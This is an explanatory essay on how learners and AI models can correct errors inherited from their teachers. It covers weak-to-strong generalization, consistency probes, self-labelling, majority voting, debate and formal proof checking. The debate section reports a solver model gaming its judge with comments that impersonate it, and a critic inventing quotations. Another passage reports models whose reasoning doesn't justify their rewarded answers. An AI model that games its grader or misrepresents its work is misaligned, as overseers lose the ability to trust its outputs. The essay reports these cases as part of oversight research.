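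Fields would lose something if their older members left sooner. In *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019) analysed the text of 20 million biomedical papers and found that younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas. But the papers most likely to do so had a young first author, who usually does the experiments, and a more experienced last author, who usually runs the laboratory. Experience may also help ideas spread. According to *Old and Connected versus Young and Creative*, a study of biomedical researchers, people close to the innovator in the network of scientists are most likely to adopt ideas from the young, while people further away are most likely to adopt them from scientists in mid-career.

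### Students who leave their teacher's topic

Scientists can take a different direction from their teachers while those teachers are still alive. Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020), in *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields*, studied 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics to find out whether good mentors make students successful or merely attract the best ones.

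Ma and colleagues compared mentors who later won a scientific prize with others who had matched them until then on 11 measures, including citations, number of students and university rank. They counted only the future prizewinners' students who had graduated before the prize, so its prestige couldn't have attracted them. The two groups of students got equally good first jobs, which suggests that they were about equally promising. Yet the future prizewinners' students were 5.2 times as likely to win a prize themselves, or about twice as likely after the researchers allowed for other differences.

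For about ten years after graduation, these students were cited less than the other group, 28 times a year on average against 37, and then they overtook it. Ma and colleagues suggest that the students had learned skills that are hard to write down, such as how to choose a problem, and that these skills took time to benefit their work.

Students did best when they worked on different topics from their mentor and wrote only a small share of their papers with the mentor. The size of the second effect is uncertain. Compared with a student who wrote no papers with the mentor, one who wrote all of them with the mentor would have 78% lower odds of winning a prize according to the article's text, but 94% lower odds according to its results table. Mentors may not recognise this pattern. In an earlier survey of 62 highly productive mentors, most named students whose careers were "essentially identical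 to their own" as their most successful.

Independence may not cause the success. Able students may be more willing to leave their mentor's topic, and prize committees may give the mentor most of the credit for joint papers. Ma and colleagues also compared students with one another, so they didn't measure how often students surpassed their teachers.

Even if independence helps a student's career, it may do little to correct the teacher's errors, because a student who moves to a new topic has little reason to test what the teacher taught about the old one. Zariski did more to expose his teachers' mistakes by staying with algebraic surfaces and changing the methods than he would have by switching topics.

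A second teacher may give students new methods without taking them away from the subject. *Intellectual synthesis in mentorship determines success in academic careers* (Liénard, Achakulvisut and colleagues, 2018) followed 18,856 researchers, mostly in biomedicine, who had one mentor for their doctorate and another afterwards. Those who trained under mentors with different expertise, and combined the two in their own work, were more likely to succeed. They were also well placed to notice where their teachers disagreed, though the study didn't record whether they found any errors that way.

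## When does a model trained on faulty answers outdo the people or models that gave them?

A majority vote among teachers can remove independent errors but not shared ones. If eleven teachers each get 70% of yes-or-no questions right, the majority is right about 92% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 70% of the time when they all make the same mistakes.

Most groups of teachers share some errors and make others independently. Suppose a textbook taught all eleven teachers the wrong answer to 20% of the questions, and they make independent errors on the rest, which they each get right 87.5% of the time. Each teacher still scores 70% overall. The majority gets nearly all the other questions right and scores about 80%, but adding a thousand more teachers wouldn't raise the score above 80%, because they would all have read the same textbook. The teachers also have to answer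 without copying one another, since later votes in an information cascade add no information.

### How a chess model takes a vote

A model that learns to imitate many people can produce their most common answer without anyone counting votes. Suppose that in a certain chess position 40% of players find the best move, and the other 60% split evenly among six bad ones. A model trained on their games learns these proportions. It does only as well as the average player if it chooses moves in the same proportions, but it plays the best move every time if it always chooses the most common one.

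A setting called temperature controls how strongly the model favours the most common move. At a temperature of 1, it chooses moves in the proportions it learned. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which in this example raises the chance of the best move from 40% to 73%. Near 0, the model almost always chooses the most common move.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with games from the chess website Lichess. They trained each model only on players rated below a certain limit, and showed it the moves and the result but not the players' ratings or the rules of chess. At a temperature near 0, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both played at about 1500. The models beat their teachers only at low temperatures. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a perfect imitator at a temperature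 of 1 can't outdo its best teacher if all the teachers are equally likely to answer each question, because its score is then the average of theirs.

A third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did not get past 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like one rated 1500 who makes random blunders, but that a player rated 1500 doesn't play like one rated 2000 who does the same. The mistakes of players rated 1500 would then be more alike, and a vote wouldn't remove them. The players rated up to 1500 did vary least in their choice of moves, which supports this explanation. However, the evidence covers only three groups of players, and the researchers could measure variety only in positions that came up in many games.

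After about the fifteenth move, most positions occur in only one game, so there is no vote to take on the exact position. The model has to treat similar positions alike, in effect taking a vote across them. Lowering the temperature raised its chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, mostly through large improvements in a few positions. We would expect this if the vote mainly removes occasional blunders. Zhang and colleagues point out that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find ideas beyond a human expert.

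### When most people are wrong

A model can learn the right answer even when most of its teachers are wrong, if their wrong answers differ. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained models on text by simulated experts about fictional people and places, so the models couldn't have learned the facts elsewhere. When each of 100 experts knew only 20% of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest, the model still got over 80% of the facts right. On a typical question, about 20 experts gave the right answer and the other 80 gave many different wrong ones, so the right answer was still the most common.

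People who know little about a subject often share the same misconception, and then the vote fails. Abreu and colleagues argue that a model can still learn the truth if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose 20 people each write one post that repeats a common mistake about the law, and a lawyer writes 50 posts that get it right. The model learns from the posts, most of which are right even though most of the people are wrong. In the experiments, models scored nearly 100% even when each expert knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they kept mainly to their own subjects. This wouldn't have corrected the human chromosome count, because the specialists who wrote most about chromosomes believed there were 48.

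A model can also combine facts when no single teacher knows them all. If one expert knows which town a woman was born in and another knows which country that town is in, the model may be able to name her country of birth. Abreu and colleagues' model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a simple guessing strategy. It answered over 60% correctly when it wrote out the intermediate step first.

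### When the student already knows more

A student can also outdo a single poor teacher by drawing on other knowledge. Suppose a beginner in French sorts sentences into "correct" and "incorrect" piles and makes some mistakes. A fluent speaker who looks through the piles will soon realise that the beginner was judging grammar, and can then sort the sentences more accurately, since the beginner's labels only have to show what the task is.

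Large language models are in a similar position to the fluent speaker, because developers first train them on enormous amounts of text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested how well a weak teacher could bring out what a stronger model had already learned. The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, did this in three steps:

1. They trained a small model on the true answers to a task and had it label new examples. This was the teacher.
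2. They trained a larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on the true answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect labels. They called this score the ceiling.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the student does better than the teacher. Burns and colleagues measured it by the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

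gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score)

In one experiment, an old image-recognition model called AlexNet labelled photographs with 56.6% accuracy. A stronger model, the student, reached 64.2% when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9% when trained on the true labels. It therefore recovered 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap, or 41.5%. A student that recovers more of its gap is not necessarily more accurate. Another student recovered 57.8% of its gap but reached only 60.7% accuracy, because it reached just 63.7% even when trained on the true labels.

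For their main experiments, Burns and colleagues used language models related to GPT-4, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. The results depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is right | Over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students | Encouraging the student to trust its own answers (from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and largest student) |
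| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, sometimes over 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | Training a series of models, each slightly larger than its teacher |
| Predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never over 20% | First training the student on the chatbot conversations without the ratings (10 to 20 points more) |

The last task, predicting people's preferences, is the most worrying. Developers use models that do this, called reward models, to rate a chatbot's answers during training. Burns and colleagues concluded that, without better methods, training on human ratings will probably work poorly for models much more capable than the raters. They couldn't explain why the students did so much worse on this task than on the language tasks.

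The method that worked best on the language tasks lets the student's answers override the teacher's labels. It trains the student towards a weighted average of the teacher's label and the student's own current answer, after rounding that answer to yes or no. For the largest students, their own answer eventually made up 75% of the average. At that weight, if the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 60% but the student's answer rounds to "no", the training target is 0.25 × 60%, or 15%. This helps only if the student is usually right when the two disagree. When the student was not much larger than the teacher, the method did slightly worse than ordinary training.

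### What disagreement can tell us

A student that agreed with its teacher on everything would be exactly as accurate as the teacher, so it has to disagree to do better. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions the student improves by at least as much as it disagrees:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between student and teacher

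All three quantities are average squared differences. For example, suppose the right answer is always twice the question, so the answer to 1 is 2 and the answer to 2 is 4. The student doesn't know this, but it can learn only rules that multiply the question by a fixed number. It chooses the number that fits its teacher's answers best. Here is what happens with two different teachers (the table gives totals instead of averages, which makes no difference to the argument):

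| | Answer to 1 | Answer to 2 | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher A | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Student of A (multiplies by 1.8) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| Teacher B | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Student of B (multiplies by 3) | 3 | 6 | 5 |

No multiplication rule gives A's answers, so A's student learns the nearest one, which happens to be close to the truth. The squared differences between A's answers and the student's add up to 1.2² + 0.6², or 1.8, and the student's squared error is lower than A's by exactly that amount. B's mistake is itself a multiplication rule, so B's student copies it perfectly and is no more accurate than B.

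The proof is a version of Pythagoras's theorem. We can treat each set of answers as a point in space. The student moves from the teacher's point to the nearest point it can reach, and the truth is also a point it can reach. If the reachable points form a straight line or a flat surface, the teacher's point, the student's point and the truth form a triangle with a right angle at the student's point, so the squared lengths of its sides add up as in the table.

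The theorem has four conditions:

- The answers are numbers, and we measure error by squared differences. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the result to tasks where the student sorts examples into categories.
- If the student can learn two rules, it can also learn any average of them. This is true when developers retrain only the last layer of a model.
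- The correct rule is among those the student can learn.
- The student finds the rule that best fits the teacher's answers, using unlimited data.

The teacher can be wrong in any way. If the third and fourth conditions hold only approximately, the theorem still applies with some additional error.

The third condition matters most, because it assumes that the student can get everything right. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the two models' roles, so the better one taught the worse one, the models' disagreement showed how much accuracy the student had lost. Someone without an answer key therefore can't tell from the disagreement alone whether the student has corrected the teacher or misunderstood it.

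Charikar and colleagues also tested the theorem on real data about the properties of molecules. They trained eight students, each on labels from a different teacher, and subtracted the disagreement between student and teacher from the teacher's error to predict which student would do best. For one property, how readily a molecule dissolves in fat, this picked the right student. But that student's error was 1.07, above the simple formula's limit of 0.90, and the other seven students also exceeded their limits. The prediction also required each teacher's error, which the researchers calculated from the true answers.

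### Errors that a student can copy

Random errors are the easiest to overcome, even with only one teacher, because a model that treats similar examples alike is in effect taking a majority vote of their labels. If 40% of yes-or-no labels are wrong at random, the majority of 11 labels is right only 75% of the time, but the majority of 101 is right about 98% of the time. More data can therefore make up for much random error, but not for a consistent error, such as labeling every fox a dog.

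Burns and colleagues trained student models on sets of labels that were equally accurate but contained different kinds of errors. Students became much more accurate than their labels when the researchers had flipped labels at random, but hardly improved on labels from a simpler model that they could imitate perfectly. They also quickly learned to copy the errors when the researchers had flipped the labels on the longest questions, since length is easy to recognise.

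The most extreme test made copying trivial by adding to each question a sentence that gave the teacher's opinion and asked what the student thought. Students recovered 0.2% of the gap on average, compared with around 20% without the sentence. The method that encourages students to trust their own answers recovered only about 5%, compared with around 80% without the added sentence.

Later theoretical work mostly supports this distinction between random and systematic errors. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) explains that a student that learns by matching a teacher's answers can smooth out random errors but inherits systematic ones, even with abundant data. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds in a simple statistical model that a student can filter out much of the teacher's random error, but that what the teacher can't represent limits how well the student can do. Matching the teacher even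 causes the student to discard things it could have learned.

Some systematic errors can be overcome, though. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) finds that, in a simple kind of neural network, a student can improve on its teacher whether the teacher's errors are mainly systematic or mainly random. In some cases the student learned as fast as any method could, even though the teacher didn't improve at all with more data. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds cases in similar networks where the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so halving the teacher's error cuts the student's to a quarter. In other cases, the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all. These results apply to networks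 simple enough to analyse mathematically, so they show what is possible rather than what usually happens in language models.

The length of training matters too. Burns and colleagues found that when the student was much larger than the teacher, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the teacher's mistakes, sometimes before it had seen every example once. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap on the language tasks, but they could identify that moment only by checking the students against the true answers. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) proves that something similar can happen in a small image-recognition network with plenty of data. The student corrects the teacher's labels early in training, and further training can undo the improvement.

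### Unusual examples

A model can learn a systematic error from a coincidence in its training data. In one standard set of photographs, all but 5% show water birds in front of water or land birds in front of land. A teacher trained on these photographs may classify the bird partly by the background.

In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) had such a teacher label photographs for a stronger student. When the student's photographs also contained 5% exceptions, the student did better than the teacher. Its advantage shrank as the share of exceptions rose towards half, even though a more balanced set might be expected to help it learn that the background doesn't matter. This was probably because the teacher mislabelled many of the exceptions in the same way. In their mathematical model, a large enough mismatch between the teacher's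 photographs and the student's can stop the student from beating the teacher, however many photographs it sees.

Liu and colleagues increased accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about, with a smaller penalty for confidently disagreeing with a label. When the teacher had learned from the unbalanced photographs, the method worked partly by removing many of the exceptions, which the teacher was most likely to have mislabelled. Burns and colleagues had tried a similar method on language tasks, keeping only the examples the teacher was most confident about, but it helped only when the labels were very bad. A teacher's confidence is a poor guide when its errors are systematic. *Trust Functions* (2026) warns that confidently wrong labels can ruin a student's training when the student's examples differ from those the teacher learned from.

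### Students that resemble their teachers

If students gain by not sharing their teacher's errors, they should gain more from a teacher whose errors differ from theirs. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested this with 12 pairs of language models on 15 sets of questions. They needed a measure of similarity that allows for chance agreement, because two accurate models will agree on most questions anyway. For example, if two models are each right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, they will be both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, or 82% in total. If the actual total is 91%, halfway from 82% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. The researchers refined this measure to account for which wrong answers the models give and how confident the models are.

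In one study, student models gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their teacher. More capable models also tended to make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, developers who pool answers from several leading models as teachers will benefit less than the number of models suggests.

Most of these experiments used labels, but developers increasingly train models by rewarding correct final answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that some models quickly reach the highest reward they will get in training without learning to solve new problems. They give the right answers, but their written reasoning doesn't justify those answers, which suggests memorisation. Training the models on worked reasoning first helped them learn from poor supervision, but training them on the same problems without the reasoning did not.

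### How realistic are the experiments?

In all these experiments the researchers had the true answers. Burns and colleagues used them to train the teachers, to find the ceiling and to score the students. While developing their methods, they also checked the results against the true answers many times, which could have led them to choose methods that happened to suit those tasks, so they set aside their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end. Someone with a real unanswered question couldn't calculate how much of the gap a student had recovered, or know whether a new training method had made the student better or worse.

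The teachers were also small models rather than people, and people may make errors that are easier to copy. Burns and colleagues found that larger students copied fewer of their teacher's mistakes, but these students had never learned to imitate small models. Language models do learn from vast amounts of human writing, and they become very good at predicting what people will say. A student that can predict its human teacher's mistakes may repeat them, as the students repeated the small models' mistakes when each question included the teacher's opinion.

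The students had another advantage, because the text they had already learned from probably contained answers to questions much like those in the tests. The experiment with photographs partly addresses this concern, because those students had learned from unlabeled images and still did better than AlexNet.

An inherited error usually appears in the published literature as well as in the teacher's lessons. A language model trained on everything biologists had written by 1950 would have learned that humans have 48 chromosomes before a teacher labelled any examples. Random mistakes in the teacher's labels would not have held the model back much, but it would have been unlikely to give the correct answer, 46.

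## Can a model find its teachers' errors by looking for contradictions?

Wang refuted a famous theorem using only arithmetic, and Regnault discredited mercury thermometers by showing that they disagreed with one another. Neither had correct answers to check against. AI researchers have tried a similar approach with language models, replacing labels with tests of whether a model's answers are consistent with one another. They hope these tests will correct a model that has learned both a misconception and the facts that refute it, even if its teachers believed the misconception.

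### Reading answers from inside a model

A model trained to imitate people may repeat a common misconception even if it has also learned the truth. A year before the weak-to-strong experiments, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to get around this by reading answers from a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Their method, contrast-consistent search, needs no labels:

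1. Turn each question into two statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
2. Run both statements through the model and record the activations. Subtract the average for all "yes" statements from each "yes" statement, and do the same for "no", so that the last word no longer gives the two groups away.
3. Train a probe, a simple formula that turns the activations for a statement into a probability that it is true. Training makes the following penalty as small as possible:

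penalty = (p_yes + p_no − 1)² + (the smaller of p_yes and p_no)²

Exactly one of the two statements is true, so their probabilities should add up to 1, and training penalizes the probe if they don't. Training also penalizes uncertainty, because otherwise the probe could assign 50% every time. Probabilities of 90% and 20% give a penalty of 0.1² + 0.2², or 0.05, while 50% and 50% give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' ordinary answers and 83.7% for probes trained on the correct answers. After Burns and colleagues showed one model a list of wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of its ordinary answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe did as well as before. However, the method sorts questions into two groups without showing which group is "yes". The researchers reported whichever choice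 gave the higher accuracy, and they needed the correct answers to know which one that was.

### Consistency without truth

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy these conditions perfectly. Suppose a probe gives "yes" a probability of 100% and "no" 0% when a question has an even number of letters, and does the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 100% and the probe is always fully confident, so it receives no penalty, even though its answers don't depend on what the questions mean.

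The proof shows only that such probes are possible, so the researchers also tested what the method finds in practice. They gave a model film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each one. The probes then did no better than chance on the reviews, and many of them had learned to tell bananas from sheds with perfect accuracy. In a more realistic version, the text said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive, or negative, again at random. The probes reported Alice's opinion instead of the tone of the review. (They may not have represented her opinion as such, since it would have been enough to notice whether the same word appeared twice.)

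Stricter consistency tests might rule out a probe that detects the word "banana", but Farquhar and colleagues doubt that they would rule out one that tracks Alice's opinion. To predict what people write, a model probably has to represent the beliefs of different political groups, cultures and famous individuals, and those beliefs can also be consistent. A teacher's beliefs can be consistent too, so a probe could pass every test and still track what the teacher thinks.

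### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had a model label its own training examples, and looked for labels that were easy to predict from one another as well as free of contradictions. For instance, if a model sees the claim "honesty is more harmless than lying" with the label "true", it will find it easier to predict "true" for "writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests", because both claims fit the same idea of harmlessness. The score for a set of labels is:

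score = α × (sum of the log probabilities of each label, given all the others) − (number of contradictions)

The rules for contradictions are simple. Two different answers to a maths problem can't both be right, and A can't be better than B if B is better than A. Without such rules, the model could label every claim "true", which would make each label easy to predict.

Wen and colleagues usually set α between 20 and 50. At 50, raising the probability of a single label from 60% to 90% adds about 20 points to the score, whereas a contradiction costs only one or two. The search therefore removes contradictions directly instead of relying on the penalty:

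1. Label about eight examples at random and fix any contradictions.
2. Pick another example, which may already have a label, and give it the label that the model considers most likely in view of the others.
3. If this contradicts an existing label, try every consistent pair of labels for the two examples and choose the pair with the best score.
4. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score falls, usually undo the change, but sometimes keep it, especially early on, so that the search doesn't get stuck.

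Steps 2 to 4 repeat until every example has a label, which takes about two to four rounds per example. The researchers then train the model on the labels. Its accuracy on new examples was close to what it achieved with correct labels:

| Task | Trained on its own labels | Trained on correct labels | Trained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem right? | 77.0% | 78.1% | – |
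| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 90.9% | 92.0% | – |
| Which chatbot answer is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | – | 65.5% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 79.7% | 80.5% | – |

People who tried the last task were right only about 60% of the time, so the model had a skill its human teachers lacked.

The chatbot result is less impressive as a correction of human error. Each human training label came from one person, while the "correct" answers in the test were majority votes by four people. A model can score well by avoiding individual people's random mistakes, but a mistake that most people share becomes the "correct" answer.

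Wen and colleagues also used the method to train a chat assistant based on Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on maths and code. They think the human labels were of higher quality for maths and code, and note that their method can't go beyond what the model already knows.

To show where the method fails, the researchers invented a person who prefers any poem that mentions the sun. The model did no better than chance at predicting this person's choices. It had learned a lot about what people consider good poetry, but that doesn't depend on whether a poem mentions the sun.

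### Were the tests too easy?

Two follow-ups in 2026 made these results look less remarkable. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found that methods using far less compute did nearly as well. Showing a model a few examples with random labels closed 53% to 93% of the gap between its untrained accuracy and its accuracy with correctly labelled examples. Feeding the model's own predictions back to it as examples, after removing contradictions, closed 83% to 100% of the gap. So most of the benefit came from making the task clear to the model.

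They also had trouble reproducing the original method. On the chatbot comparisons, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75% and then fell to about 46%, and someone without the answers wouldn't have known when to stop. With about 30,000 training examples instead of 2,000, correct labels improved accuracy by roughly another 10 percentage points, while the simpler methods mostly didn't improve.

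The result for common misconceptions has a more basic flaw, because Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to define contradictions for this task. Their rule required any two claims about a question to get the same label if both were true or both were false. For example, four claims named London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city that isn't a seat of national government. The rule forced the model to label all four true or all four false. Since they can't all be true, this left only the correct answer, that all four are false.

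In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran harder tests of contrast-consistent search and several other methods, though not of Wen and colleagues' search itself. None of the methods they tested was reliable. When they added a note saying that a character agreed with one of two maths solutions, chosen at random, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they asked whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method sorted the statements by political leaning instead.

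Methods without labels also did poorly when the examples were unbalanced. After training on computer commands that were at least 99% safe, none of them could pick the malicious sequence out of a safe and a malicious one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained on correct labels for a much easier task reached 87% with the larger of two models. Canavan and colleagues warn that failures like these would go unnoticed in real use, because people would use methods without labels only when they had no correct answers to check against.

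### Asking the same model again

A simpler check is to ask a model the same question many times and take its most common answer. Like a vote among teachers, this removes random errors but not systematic ones, according to *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026). If a model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, a vote among 101 attempts is wrong about 98% of the time, so voting makes the model more consistent but less accurate.

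Training on the winning answer can make this worse. According to *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a wrong answer that wins the vote earns a reward, which makes it more common in the next round, and the model may eventually give no other answer. The growing agreement adds no evidence that the answer is correct, as in an information cascade.

But training on wrong votes can also help. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) trained a model on 32 problems whose winning answers were nearly all wrong, and the model still improved on other maths problems. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) offers an explanation. In a typical batch, a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to that problem, so the effect of wrong labels depends on whether many of them push the model in the same direction. Widely held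 misconceptions probably would, unlike scattered errors.

### Argument as a check

A model might also find an error by arguing with another model. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method, called debate, in 2018. Two models argue about an answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, decides which is right. The judge may not be able to find a flaw alone but may recognise one that a debater points out.

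Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested this at Google DeepMind by training a single model as both a solver, which wrote solutions to difficult maths problems, and a critic, which argued that those solutions were wrong. A weaker model then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If six votes favoured the solver, its reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure progress.

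| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Weaker judge alone | 72.6% |
| Weaker judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training with correct answers. The gain is only two percentage points, but it lasted. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell as the solver learned to fool the judge, for example by inserting comments that impersonated it. Someone without the correct answers couldn't have known to stop training at the peak, so a method that stays near its best is more useful than a two-point gain implies.

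Kenton and colleagues had to restrict the critic to get this result. In early trials it won almost every time by writing long arguments, which convinced the judge more easily. Limiting it to between 50 and 150 words solved the problem but left little room to explain a subtle mistake. When the researchers weakened the judge further, the critic often bluffed, even inventing quotations from the solution. Letting the solver reply partly offset this.

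### When debate doesn't help

Debate gives mixed results when the models haven't been trained to debate. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, compared debate with letting a model defend its own answer without a critic. They used five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. The critic improved the judge's score for telling right answers from wrong ones by 7 to 16 percentage points with three of the pairs, and made no difference with the other two.

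In the successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. For example, the critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge can then work through it, just as Artin could check Wang's counterexample. In the other pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less once it had the critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but in *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), the same researchers added maths problems and again found that debate helps only if the judge is capable enough.

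Debate can help people who start with a false belief. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) chose unfamiliar topics in science and technology. About half of their judges began with a mistaken idea, such as the belief that supersonic aircraft never existed. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about a more specific claim, people chose the true statement out of two 57.6% of the time, up from 41.3%. Hearing a single model argue for one side did not help. Many people still remained mistaken after the debate, and random guessing would have been right 50% of the time.

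Among AI judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had panels of AI judges discuss their verdicts. When the judges on a panel were all alike, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong.

### A consistent set of wrong answers

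A model trained on the biology of 1950 might answer questions about human chromosomes like this:

| Question | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many are in a body cell? | 48 | 46 |
| How many are in an egg or sperm? | 24 | 23 |
| How many in a body cell are not sex chromosomes? | 46 | 44 |
| How many does a person with one extra have? | 49 | 47 |
| How many does a woman with only one X have? | 47 | 45 |

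The model's five answers are all wrong, but they are consistent with each other. The chromosomes in an egg and a sperm add up to the number in a body cell, and removing the two sex chromosomes from 48 leaves 46. If we write n for the number in an egg, the other answers are 2n, 2n − 2, 2n + 1 and 2n − 1. These are consistent whether n is 23, 24 or 30, so somebody has to count chromosomes to find n.

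None of the methods above would likely expose the error. A probe could confidently accept 48 and reject every other number, and each label would be easy to predict from the rest. Repeated attempts would give the same answers. In a debate, the model defending 46 would have no published count to cite, and the judge would have learned from the same textbooks.

Experiments on artificial errors support the same conclusion. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) explains why models trained on contradictory answers tend to prefer the correct ones. Errors that follow no pattern are harder to predict than the truth, so training tends to filter them out. In the main experiments, models of every size showed no preference for the truth when the false answers followed a coherent rule. Models did prefer the truth to one false rule of a different kind, for reasons that remain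 unclear. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) shows that, in theory, a model can improve itself by becoming more coherent if what it learned beforehand is already close to the truth.

Physicists also used a contradiction to find the error in Millikan's value for the electron's charge, but one of the two conflicting values was new. It came from measurements with X-rays and a ruled grating, which didn't depend on Millikan's work. A model that tests its answers for consistency, by contrast, compares only things it has already learned.

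Debate is less limited in this way when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Elasky and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate could beat one-sided advice when the debaters could read a passage hidden from the judge, and that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Debaters that are copies of one model can give a weaker judge new information, but they have no outside evidence against an error they both learned.

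In mathematics, a model can find an error using only what it has already learned. Grunwald's theorem contradicts ordinary arithmetic, so a model that had learned both could have refuted the theorem by trying the number 16. A model might even have corrected the chromosome count from photographs already in print, but only by counting the chromosomes in the pictures instead of relying on the captions.

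Developers can also let a model gather new evidence. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives answers that pass a check by an outside tool more weight in the vote among the model's answers, which can overturn a wrong majority. The result of a calculation on a computer doesn't depend on how often the model has seen a wrong answer, so it can contradict the model even when all of the model's attempts agree.

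## What errors have AI systems found in the human record?

A model can catch its own mistakes by running a calculation. Mathematicians have a stricter tool, the proof checker, which is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows logically from what came before. In 2026 AI companies used models to translate many human proofs into a form that these programs can read, and found mistakes in some of the proofs. But a person found the clearest mistake so far with little help from AI, and the press exaggerated another.

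### How a proof checker exposes a gap

Formalization means rewriting a mathematical argument in a language that lets a computer check every step. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that people could in theory check the steps by hand, but there are far too many. Most recent work uses a language called Lean.

Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith (2026) give a small example of an omitted assumption in *The Future of AI-assisted Physics*. The kinetic energy of a particle, ½mv², is never negative. A physicist sees this at once, but Lean accepts it only if the user states that the mass m is positive, since the claim can fail for negative m. Authors often leave out facts like this, usually without harm. But readers can't easily tell a harmless omission from a serious one, such as Grunwald's failure to treat the prime 2 separately.

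In December 2026 Google DeepMind released formal versions of a collection of papers, including one from 2018 by the computer scientist Noam Zeilberger. The formalization exposed a faulty step in the proof of a lemma and supplied an easy fix. Zeilberger (2026) wrote that the mistake was obvious in hindsight. He thinks the referees missed it because they believed the lemma, which was true, and read the passage a little too quickly. Voevodsky had blamed a similar habit for letting his own errors go unnoticed.

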